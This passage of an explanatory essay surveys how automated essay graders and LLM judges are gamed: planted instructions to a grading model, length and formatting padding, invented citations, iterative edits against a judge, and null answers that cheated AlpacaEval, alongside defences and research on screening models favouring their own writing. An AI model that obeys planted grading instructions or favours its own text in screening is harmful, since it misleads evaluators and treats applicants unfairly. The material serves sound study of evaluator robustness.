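Planted instructions are another new risk. If a candidate had added a line to her GRE essay asking for a top mark, e-rater would have counted its words like any others. A language model might follow the instruction, as a screening model might follow one in a job application. Planting an instruction is also riskier for a pupil than padding, because she can defend a long paragraph as her honest best effort, but a teacher who finds an instruction to the grader will know what it was for.

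The biggest change may be that pupils can now probe the grader more easily. Perelman had to pay for each practice test, and Edgenuity's pupils got their feedback after they had submitted an answer. A pupil who knows which model her teacher uses and has the marking criteria can ask the same model to grade her draft at home, revise it and ask again as often as she likes. Her version of the model and her instructions may differ from the teacher's, but she will still learn roughly what raises the score, even without a published list of biases.

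To learn how well its grader resists gaming, a school would have to ask some pupils to raise their scores without improving their essays, then have teachers mark the essays without knowing which ones those pupils wrote. Comparing the model's scores with teachers' scores on last year's essays would not be enough, since e-rater did well on that kind of test and could still be gamed.

### When writing to the rubric is learning

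Many teachers would object to treating disclosure as a danger. They share their marking criteria before pupils start writing an essay. Pupils who know they must support each claim with evidence are more likely to do it, and hiding the criteria would make the marks less fair without teaching pupils anything.

This is a good argument, and software can serve the same purpose. Education Week (2017) describes a pupil who revised his essay, drawing on more of his vocabulary, after a program showed him that he kept using the same words. In another class, a teacher saw from the program that her eighth-graders relied too heavily on simple sentences, so she went over complex ones again, and their next essays improved. The pupils may have cared only about the score, but they wrote better, like the borrower who starts paying her bills on time to please a lender.

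A rubric mostly names the qualities an essay should have, whereas a description of e-rater names the proxies it measures. A pupil has to find evidence to meet the criterion "supports claims with evidence", but she can meet "uses long, rare words" by memorising a list. Whether a criterion works as a quality or a proxy also depends on who applies it. A teacher can reasonably ask for "varied vocabulary" because she will notice if the new words don't fit. If a program applies the same criterion by counting rare words, pupils have a reason to write the kind of prose that BABEL produced.

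One might therefore call a change learning if a careful human reader would also give the essay a higher mark for it. This test works for the pupil who varied his vocabulary, and it correctly rules out repeated paragraphs and keyword lists, but it is too harsh on writers whose subtle transitions e-rater undervalued. If one of them adds a few plain connecting words, her machine score may rise while her human score stays the same, but the rise only corrects a machine score that was too low.

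A fairer test is whether the change brings the machine's score closer to the one careful readers would give. By this standard, she corrected an error. Lazare Simmons may have partly corrected an error and partly gamed the grader. If his teacher would have given his original answer 80 instead of the machine's 50, the first 30 points he gained were a correction and the other 20 were gaming, though the list of words taught him nothing about history.

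Agreement with human readers shows that a machine grades well only if the readers themselves grade well. NCTE complains that human readers appear to agree with machines because testing companies train them to score like machines, for instance by telling them not to judge whether an essay's information is accurate. ETS's research gives this complaint some support. When its researchers added features that measured an essay's content, e-rater's agreement with human scores hardly improved, and the researchers concluded that the readers had not given content much weight either.

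The harm from gaming an automated grader also depends on what the grade is used for. Asked about the keyword trick in Marketplace's *Automated test grading has moved way past Scantron bubble sheets* (2020), an interviewee named Oranje said that a system so easy to game needs revisiting, but that a tool for helping pupils learn has different requirements from one that decides admissions. A pupil who fools a practice program mainly deprives herself of useful feedback, while one who fools an admissions test may take another applicant's place.

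A teacher can publish a grading rubric with little risk if a person reads the essays. Publishing the proxies a machine uses for good writing is harder to defend on educational grounds. It would be fairer to uncoached candidates, but it would also give every school a reason to teach bad writing. Perelman expects that if machines grade important exams, teachers will have to drill pupils in word lists and inflated prose. He would stop using computers to grade exams but keep them in the classroom, where they can help pupils revise.

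## LLM judges and the published lists of their biases

Outsiders learn an LLM judge's biases by experiment, because the judge has no formula to release like the one Colombian officials received or the features that e-rater's designers described. Since 2023, they have published a long list of these biases. Benchmark designers have used the list to correct their judges, and in 2026 a team of computer scientists used it to raise scores.

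Most of these experiments concern chatbot rankings, where the strategic user is a company or research group that wants its model near the top.

### Comparing two answers or scoring one

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. Collecting votes is slow and expensive, so *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could replace the voters. GPT-4's judgments matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

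A judge that compares answers in pairs can pick the better one or declare a tie. Comparing every model with every other takes 45 pairings for 10 models and 4,950 for 100. Grading answers one at a time takes fewer judgments, but the judge may miss small differences, and scores tend to shift when the operator switches to another judge model.

LLM judges are more accurate when they can check an answer against a reference solution. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when Zheng and colleagues supplied a reference solution. Essays, cover letters and most chatbot conversations have no reference solution, so their appearance can have more influence on the judgment.

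### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers measure position bias by showing a judge the same two answers twice, reversing their order the second time. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of very similar answers. As judges, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and an early version of Claude for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Part of Claude's bias came from the name "Assistant A" rather than the position, and its consistency rose to 56% when the researchers renamed the assistants.

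One test of length bias used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 padded each answer by restating the list items without adding information. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time.

Tests of formatting and tone follow the same plan. A researcher presents a text both as plain prose and with headings and bullet points, or rewrites it in a more cheerful tone without changing the facts. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which a wrong answer gets professional formatting or invented citations while the right answer stays plain. The first kind of test measures how much a feature affects the judge's choice when the content is equal, and the second shows whether appearance can outweigh an error.

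Some experiments change only a label on the answers. *The Judge Who Never Admits* added a note dating one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the dates. The swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual questions and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing, always towards the answer labelled as newer. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) tested the effect of language by translating questions and answers into Chinese or a mixture of Chinese and English, with instructions to preserve every error. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of the verdicts changed.

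A judge may also give a different verdict when it sees the same input again, so a careful test subtracts the changes that would have happened anyway. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) does this and also sets a minimum size for a bias. Without that minimum, nearly every test would find a bias, because when a judge almost always repeats its verdicts, even a few changes are statistically significant. A strategic user therefore learns little about which biases are worth exploiting from a published list that reports only significance.

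### How AlpacaEval corrected for length

AlpacaEval gives every chatbot the same 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, and the chatbot's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its response.

AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the responses from the start, but they did not correct for length because human raters in their data also preferred longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public ranking, entrants could exploit the judge's preference for length far more than they could have exploited a human reader's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by comparing the baseline model with itself. The model won 22.9% of the time against its own normal answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

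Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both responses had been the same length. It starts with a regression fitted to the judge's verdicts:

chance of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The model term captures how much better or worse the chatbot is than the baseline overall. The instruction term accounts for some tasks being harder for the baseline than others. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two responses, but levels off because each further paragraph adds less than the one before.

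After fitting the regression, the designers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose a chatbot is exactly as good as the baseline on every task but writes longer answers, which gives it a length term of 0.6. Its raw win rate is logistic(0.6), or about 65%. Without the length term, it is logistic(0), or 50%.

The correction narrowed the baseline's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models in the comparison, this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

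Some chatbots' rankings changed a lot. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places, and its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. One model built on the open-source Mistral, whose answers were more than twice as long, dropped eight places. Open-source models trained on preference ratings lost the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the length bias, but it doesn't prove intent. Human raters like long answers, so training a model to please them may lengthen its answers even if its developers aren't thinking about AlpacaEval.

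It is also unclear how much a developer would have needed the research papers. Anyone could compare the lengths and win rates on the public ranking, or ask a model for more detail and run the benchmark again. But the maintainers needed a measurement of the length bias before they could subtract it, so publishing it probably helped them more than it helped developers trying to exploit it.

Entrants could exploit the correction by cutting many of their answers short, because the regression then attributed the poor results to length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, and a win rate that should have been 3.7% came out at 25.9%. Adding a penalty to the regression for large length effects reduced the win rate to 12.2%. The method also removes the effect of length when the extra length is useful, because it assumes that people want to compare chatbots as if their answers were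 equally long.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that giving the same answer to every prompt, with no useful content, achieved a win rate of 76.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, or 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length.

### Five judges in April 2026

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared the biases of five LLM judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Part of the test used pairs of answers with the same content, for which the right verdict is a tie. In 50 pairs the answers were identical. In others, one answer was wordier, or had headings and other formatting while the other was plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the tested feature, such as wordiness or formatting, minus the share for the other answer, so it runs from −1 to +1.

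Position bias was at most 0.04 in every judge, which Soumik calls negligible. The other biases were much larger:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for the formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatting can make a text easier to read, so a preference for it might be legitimate. Soumik checked this by showing 30 of the pairs to two people, who chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Two people are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but most of the judges chose the formatted answer much more often than they did.

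The judges also distinguished padding from completeness. When Soumik cut answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version contained more substance, all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 rewarded the added substance and slightly penalised filler, roughly as a good human marker would.

Soumik tested the effect of position only on identical answers, so the finding is narrower than it sounds. Zheng and colleagues had found in 2023 that judges called identical answers a tie but often reversed their verdicts on similar answers when the answers switched places. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found the same contrast in newer models. Identical plain answers always tied, but order mattered when one of the two answers displayed citations.

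Other 2026 results show that order still affects verdicts on answers that differ. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments about advertising in chatbot responses, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on average changed between 21% and 32% of their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order. Some of these changes may be inconsistency rather than a preference for one position. *Reliability without Validity* measured a position bias of 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Soumik's five judges, but only 0.002 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, stronger judges had less position and length bias, but some remained.

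A judge's bias also depends on the task. *Reliability without Validity* gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a modest position bias of 0.041. But when the same model compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), it strongly favored the second one. The order affected its verdict in 908 comparisons. It chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of them, and the summary shown first both times in only one. A published bias may therefore be much weaker or stronger in the task that a strategic user cares about.

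### Which corrections worked

Soumik also tried nine ways of running a judge on 400 comparisons that humans had also judged. In the most successful one, the judge scored both answers on five criteria, wrote out its reasoning, and then repeated the process with the answers in reverse order. If the two verdicts differed, the result was a tie.

This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, and both gains remained statistically significant after a strict correction for running many tests. Llama's agreement rose from 65.0% to 69.5%, but that gain was not significant after the correction. Asking Claude only to reason step by step brought it to 65.2%, and Soumik is inconsistent about whether that gain was significant after the correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. The best result in the study came from Gemini 2.5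 Flash, a cheap model that cost about a tenth of a cent per evaluation.

The results were different on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. Judging twice in opposite orders reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%. When the two verdicts disagreed, the procedure recorded a tie, even though one answer was clearly better. Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. An evaluator who expects strategic users should probably give more weight to the LLMBar results, since people who tailor their submissions are trying to make them superficially attractive.

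No correction removed the judges' preference for formatting, and none reduced length bias in every judge. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the formatting preference from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting.

### Turning the published list into higher scores

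In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) compiled eight kinds of edits from earlier papers on judges' biases, including extra length, a cheerful tone, formatting and emoji. A program applied the edits to an answer, received the judge's score and tried again, up to 25 times. On two chatbot benchmarks, this raised scores by one to two points on a nine-point scale. Planted instructions raised scores less with all five judges, although each instruction was tried only once.

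The team then tested the method on an AI reviewer of machine-learning papers. They compared it with two simpler methods: repeatedly rewriting the text for fluency and clarity, and choosing at random from the published biases. The table gives the average review scores.

| Judge | Original | General rewriting | Random picks from the published biases | Picks adapted to feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
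| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the score rose by 1.96 points in total. General rewriting, which needed no knowledge of the judge's biases, accounted for 1.17 points, or about 60%. Picking at random from the published biases added 0.47 points, and adapting the picks to the judge's feedback added another 0.32. The breakdown was similar for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With o3-mini and Qwen3, scores rose by half a point at most, and the published biases contributed almost none of that.

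Some of the gain from general rewriting may have been deserved, since a clearer text is better. The edits from the published list are harder to defend, although Yang and colleagues describe them as preserving the meaning. One adds an invented citation, which is falsification. The researchers had GPT-5 rate how well each kind of edit preserved meaning, with 1 as a perfect score. Extra length scored 1.00 and the invented citation 0.72.

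These figures do not measure the effect of publishing the biases, because all three methods could check the judge's scores repeatedly and keep the highest-scoring versions. Even the random picks benefited from this feedback, which a real author who had only read about the biases would not have had.

The chatbot benchmarks provide a partial check, because the team also tested a single rewrite without feedback on them. On AlpacaEval questions with factual answers, scored one at a time, that rewrite raised scores by 1.38 points. Repeated rewriting with feedback raised them by 1.86, random picks from the published biases by 2.73, and adaptive picks by 2.85. Having a varied set of edits therefore helped much more than choosing among them adaptively. The published lists supply such a set, though many people could guess without reading any papers that length, formatting and a confident tone help.

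The paper-review results also can't show what an author would gain at a real conference, where people read the submissions too. Other AI models wrote the papers, and the description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether the program edited the papers or reviews of them.

*Review Arcade* (2026) found a much less reliable effect. A language model revised papers over ten rounds, under instructions not to make profound changes to the content. An AI reviewer then gave 36% of the papers a higher score, 42% the same score and 22% a lower one. Yang's program was less likely to end up with an edit that lowered the score because it dropped the worst-scoring versions, which an author who cannot see the scores is unable to do.

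Yang and colleagues also tested defences. The first subtracted the estimated effect of length, headings and similar features from each score, much as AlpacaEval does for length. This barely changed the average score of edited answers on AlpacaEval, which was 8.55 before the correction and 8.57 after. Randomly varying the wording of the judge's instructions worked better, cutting the gain from editing in one test from 3.11 points to 1.77.

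The strongest defence was to have another model strip the style from every answer before it was judged. On AlpacaEval, this lowered the edited answers' score from 8.55 to 6.67, close to the 6.29 that unedited answers received after the same treatment. But on the second benchmark it also lowered the score of good unedited answers from 6.09 to 5.45. It also costs more to run, and the team considers it unsuitable for scientific papers, where rewriting might distort the author's meaning.

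### What it is worth to know the judge

Yang and colleagues measured 18 features of the edited answers and estimated how each one affected each judge's scores. All five judges rewarded length and italics but differed on other features. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gave higher scores to answers with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave lower ones. Soumik found a similar split on length: Llama's scores clearly favoured longer answers, while Claude's slightly penalised them.

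The team then tested the edited answers that had succeeded with one judge on the others. Success rates were low, though answers tailored to Qwen3 worked comparatively well on other judges. Answers tailored to other judges seldom worked on Qwen3. The researchers suspect that developers have trained other models on Qwen3's output, and that those models picked up its preferences.

A strategic user therefore benefits from knowing which model is the judge. If she doesn't know, she has to rely on biases that most judges share, because an edit that raises her score with one judge may lower it with another. An evaluator could pick the judge at random from several different models for each submission. That would probably make it less effective to tailor an answer to one judge, but it would not help against biases that all the models share.

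Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) found in *BIASSCOPE* that some biases do carry over between models. Using a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found ten biases and used them to write more tempting versions of wrong answers. When each wrong answer was paired with a right one, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, though Doubao-Seed-1.6 did so in only 20.4%. The researchers kept only pairs that another model had judged wrongly, so these error rates are higher than the same biases would cause in ordinary answers.

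The two results are compatible. Yang's team took finished answers, each tailored to a particular model over many rounds, and tried them on other judges. Lai's team did the same with general types of bias, such as a preference for anything that sounds new. A broad list of biases can therefore be useful even to someone who doesn't know the judge, but using the fine details requires knowing it.

### How cheaply users can find biases themselves

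Lai and colleagues automated the search for biases. A larger model rewrites wrong answers to make them more tempting, then examines the judge's resulting mistakes and proposes biases that might explain them. The program keeps a proposed bias only if it makes the judge err more often on a separate set of questions. It found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small models, with fewer in the stronger ones. Asking a judge to explain its mistakes in more depth helped a little, raising the count from 43 to 48 in one model. A judge's explanations can therefore suggest where to look for biases, even though they often omit what influenced its decision.

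The team used small models because a full search on commercial ones would have been too expensive. Testing a single suspected bias costs much less. Yin needed 3,352 calls per judge to study the effect of language, and Soumik's evaluations cost about $0.001 each with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. At those prices, a test of Yin's size would cost roughly $3 to $50 per judge, and 25 attempts at improving one short answer would cost less than 40 cents. Long documents would cost more.

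These sums are trivial for a company that wants to climb a ranking, so keeping the list of biases secret would hardly slow it down. Many individuals could afford them too, but they would also need access to the same judge and a rough idea of its instructions. For anyone else, a published list may be the only source of information. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their method could also be used for targeted attacks, and they call for stronger ethical guidelines.

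### Newer judges

The judges that Yang's team attacked date from 2025 or earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, from October 2026, ran twelve bias tests on newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Averaged over the tests, the typical 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce. GPT-4o, released in 2024, changed 8.7, and GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14.0. By this measure, judges have not become less biased since GPT-4o.

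The individual biases have changed, however. In the standard length test, padding changed 16 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 3 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1 each for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another version of the test lengthened the better of the two answers, which changed 19 verdicts in 100 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 14 for Claude and 13 for Gemini, compared with 4 for GPT-4o. The better answer should already have been winning, so most of these changes probably went against it.

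If so, padding a good answer because a 2023 paper reported that judges favor longer answers is now more likely to hurt a user than help. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* did not test answers tailored over many rounds, so it can't show whether the newest judges would resist the kind of attack Yang's team carried out.

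## Résumés written by the model that screens them

Most published biases concern features that a writer can add to any text, such as headings or extra length. Self-preference is harder to exploit, because the applicant has to write her résumé with the same model the employer uses, and few employers say which one that is. Her advantage also depends on what her rivals submit. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, models strongly favoured their own text over text by people, but their preferences among models were weaker and less consistent.

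### Two summaries of the same person

The experiment used 2,245 résumés from the website LiveCareer. Real job seekers wrote them before generative AI was common. Xu, Li and Jiang changed only the executive summary, a short paragraph in which the candidate describes herself. They deleted the original, gave the rest of the résumé to a language model and asked for a new summary of 30 to 80 words.

Each of nine models then acted as the screener. It received two summaries of the same candidate, its own and the original, in random order, and had to choose the stronger one. It did not receive the rest of the résumé or a job description. Eight of the nine chose their own summaries more often than the originals, by margins of 26 to 98 percentage points.

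Some of that margin may reflect better summaries. In one example from the paper, the original summary describes the candidate's attitude and problem-solving. Several models' versions add a degree and fluency in English and Twi, taken from elsewhere in the résumé. A screener that prefers those versions is partly responding to the extra information.

To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers fitted a regression to each screener's choices. It controls for features such as length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé, and its coefficient β measures how much it helps a summary to be the screener's own. They then calculated the bias as a difference between two probabilities:

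bias = e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

The first term is the chance that the screener picks its own summary when the measured features are equal, and the second is the chance that it picks the other one. For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, so e^β is about 10. GPT-4o would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human's 9 times, and the difference is a bias of 82%. The lowest bias among the larger models was 67%, which means that model picked its own summary about 83 times in 100.

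The researchers also had 18 people compare summaries without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries even when these people preferred the original. This check was small. For each pairing of writers, three people judged 30 pairs each.

In another check, the models only polished the original summary, under instructions not to add or remove any facts. Applying the formula to the coefficients from both versions of the experiment gives these biases:

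| Screener | New summary | Polished summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 63% |

The bias fell in all six models, which suggests that the regression had not fully removed the effect of the added facts. But even with a bias of 47%, the screener chose its own version almost three times as often as the original. The polished summaries are probably the better guide for an applicant who wants a chatbot to help with the wording of her résumé but not to decide its content.

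The shortlisting figures, an advantage of 23% to 60%, come from a simulation with 30 rounds for each of 24 occupations. In each round, the screener received both versions of five candidates' summaries and chose four of the ten. Without bias, it would have chosen two of each kind on average. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the car trade. The simulation assumes that half the applicants use the screener's model and half write unaided. If everyone used the same model, the advantage would disappear.

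### When both summaries come from models

DeepSeek-V3 was the most consistent in preferring its own text to other models'. It chose its own new summaries over LLaMA 3.3-70B's by a margin of 69 percentage points and over GPT-4o's by 28. After the adjustment for quality, these margins shrank to 15.5 and 12 points, which means it chose its own summaries about 58 and 56 times in 100. With polished summaries, the margins were 8.5 and 23.2 points.

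After the adjustment, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own about 59% of the time. LLaMA 3.3-70B showed little preference among new summaries, though it favoured its own polished versions over GPT-4o's. When the researchers used human judgments to control for quality, no model had a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's.

The advice to write with the employer's own model can therefore fail. An applicant facing GPT-4o would have done slightly better with DeepSeek-V3.

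The experiment did not include the comparison that would matter most to her, in which GPT-4o chooses between a human's summary and one by DeepSeek-V3. If GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's version as strongly as it favoured its own, much of the 82% would reflect a general preference for machine-written prose. A 2025 study by Walter Laurito and colleagues, which later hiring research cites, supports this explanation. It found that language models rated text by language models above text by people in several kinds of decisions.

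### Does the screener recognise its own writing?

Xu, Li and Jiang suggest that the bias comes from self-recognition, a model's ability to distinguish its own text from other text. They cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in which models that were better at this also favoured their own text more. In the résumé experiment, the larger models had the strongest bias, which fits this explanation because larger models also tend to be better at self-recognition. This evidence is indirect, since the experiment didn't test whether the screening models could recognise their own summaries.

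*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked judges to identify their own answers to other tasks. Self-preference was stronger for the answers that a judge identified as its own, especially in programming. The paper also tested whether self-preference could be explained by judges favouring any text they find predictable. Among the most predictable answers, self-preference remained clear in programming but almost vanished on medical questions.

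Some apparent self-preference may just be poor judgment, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognize that its answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing a judge's inferior answers with equally inferior ones from other models. On AlpacaEval, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of being better, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave the replacements. When the team repeated four earlier experiments with this control, only about half the results remained statistically significant.

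If the preference depends on the screener recognising its own writing, a strategic user needs that exact model to write her résumé. If the screener simply favours a familiar style, a related model might work as well, or she could imitate the style herself.

### Telling the screener to ignore origin, or outvoting it

The researchers tested both remedies, the instruction to ignore a résumé's origin and the vote among models, on the new summaries. The vote included the screener and two small models, LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, which had little or no self-preference.

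| Screener | Original bias | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction adds almost nothing to the cost of screening, but it barely helped with DeepSeek-V3. The vote worked better, reducing the bias by 60% to 71%, but these figures may overstate its value. Even replacing the two small models with coin tosses would halve any preference of the main screener, including a justified preference for the better résumé. Before relying on the vote, an employer should check that it still picks out good candidates.

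### Cover letters and newer models

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested newer models on a larger scale. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. The study included no letters written by people, so it cannot confirm the 67% to 82% bias and measures only how much one model's letters gain over another's.

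When the screeners saw only the letters, they largely agreed on which models wrote the best ones. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, while those by Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When the screeners also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. GPT-4o-mini went from 0.44 above average to 0.05 below, so an applicant who chose it from the letters-only ranking would have gained nothing with an employer who also read CVs.

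Self-preference became more noticeable when the CV was included, but remained small. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points and GPT-5-mini gave its own an extra 0.19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did not favor its own. By comparison, the average gap between well-matched and moderately matched candidates was 2.25 points when the screeners saw only CVs.

A small difference can still lose someone an interview. In the worst combination, the stronger half of the candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker half used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the mismatch, in addition to the roughly two who would have lost them if everyone had used the same model. People who can't pay for a better model are the most exposed to this, and they have no way of finding out that they missed the interview because of the model they used.

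Pagan and colleagues found that measurable features of the text explained nearly all of the screeners' preferences among writers, and that knowing which model had written a letter added almost nothing to the explanation. Similarity to the job advertisement helped most with all nine screeners, so an applicant can match her letter to the advertisement without knowing which model will read it.

The researchers think publishing their rankings poses a modest risk, because the preferences change when developers update their models. The results for GPT-4o-mini and its successor, GPT-5-mini, support this. When screeners saw only the letters, those written by the older model scored well above average, and those written by the newer one scored slightly below. But all nine screeners prefer letters that echo the advertisement, so that preference will probably last longer than the ranking of writers.

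### What the screener's name is worth

Applicants can learn from a published finding of self-preference that it helps to use the screener's model, but not which model that is. An applicant who knows the model's name can test drafts on it without having read any research, as a pupil can with her teacher's AI grader. If most of her rivals also use AI, knowing the name is therefore probably more useful to her than knowing about the bias. If most of them write unaided, she may get much of the benefit from any capable model, and withholding the name would then do little to protect her rivals.

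Guessing the screening model is easier because a few companies make most of the likely ones. The nine screeners in the cover-letter study came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. An applicant who picked one of these four at random would name the right company a quarter of the time, and knowing the employer's office software might narrow the choice further.

Knowing only the screening model's developer can also help. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises earlier research in which judges favoured models from their own family, that is, related models from the same developer. In the letters-only test, Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked letters by the older Gemini 3 Flash almost as highly as its own. But family is a rough guide. When DeepSeek V3.2 also saw the CVs, it most overrated letters from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

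Applicants may find it harder to match the screening model when an employer buys screening software from a specialist company, since they would have to find out which model that company uses. The company could also switch models without telling anyone.

If an employer screens with the most popular chatbot, everyone who happened to write with it may benefit, even if the employer keeps the chatbot's name secret. Xu, Li and Jiang warn that the favoured style could become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring. That would also hurt employers. In Pappalardo's simulation, rewriting résumés for the same posting made competing applicants look more alike, which makes it harder for a screener to tell them apart.

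Like padding an essay, using the employer's model to write a résumé is easier to defend than planting hidden text. An employer can't tell whether an applicant chose a chatbot strategically or because it was free.

### Tailoring to an imagined screener

Applicants also change how they present themselves when all they know about the screener is that it is an AI. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found this in 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who thought an AI was assessing them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive because they believed an AI would value this.

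In one experiment, people who described themselves without any assessment averaged 5.42 on a seven-point scale of analytical thinking. Those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. These differences are small, but they could change who gets selected. If an employer required a score above 6, 27% of the participants would have qualified only when they expected an AI.

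Two further experiments changed what participants believed about the algorithm. Participants who first had to consider why their expectations about it might be wrong presented themselves much as they would to a human. Those who had to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition presented themselves as even less analytical than they would to a human. Telling people that a human would make the final decision weakened the effect of AI assessment but did not remove it.

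The researchers also advertised two otherwise identical jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. The 278 applicants rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for analytical thinking when they expected an AI and 4.02 when they expected a human. The site did not allow proper random assignment, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments. A separate survey covered 1,421 applicants at a recruitment company. The company had not told them who or what was assessing them, and most suspected an algorithm. Those with stronger suspicions reported adapting more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

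The belief may also mislead applicants. In the cover-letter study, all nine screeners scored emotionally neutral letters lower when they were given only the letters. An analytical letter need not be neutral, but an applicant who removes all warmth from hers to suit a machine may well lower her score. The participants in Nairobi made a similar mistake when they changed their phone use in the wrong direction.

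Announcing that an AI will assess applications can therefore lead applicants to tailor them, even if nobody has published a bias. Laws that require this announcement could make tailoring more common. Disclosing what the screener favors might correct some wrong guesses, but it would also help applicants who want to game it.

### Evidence from real hiring

The Global Recruiter's *Candidates writing for AI, not recruiters* (2026) reports a survey by the job site CV-Library in which almost three in ten jobseekers said they drafted CVs and cover letters for AI screeners, about three times the share a year earlier. The survey does not show that this gets them interviews. In the general press, The Irish Times' *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* (October 2026) reported that the signs suggest AI does prefer its own prose.

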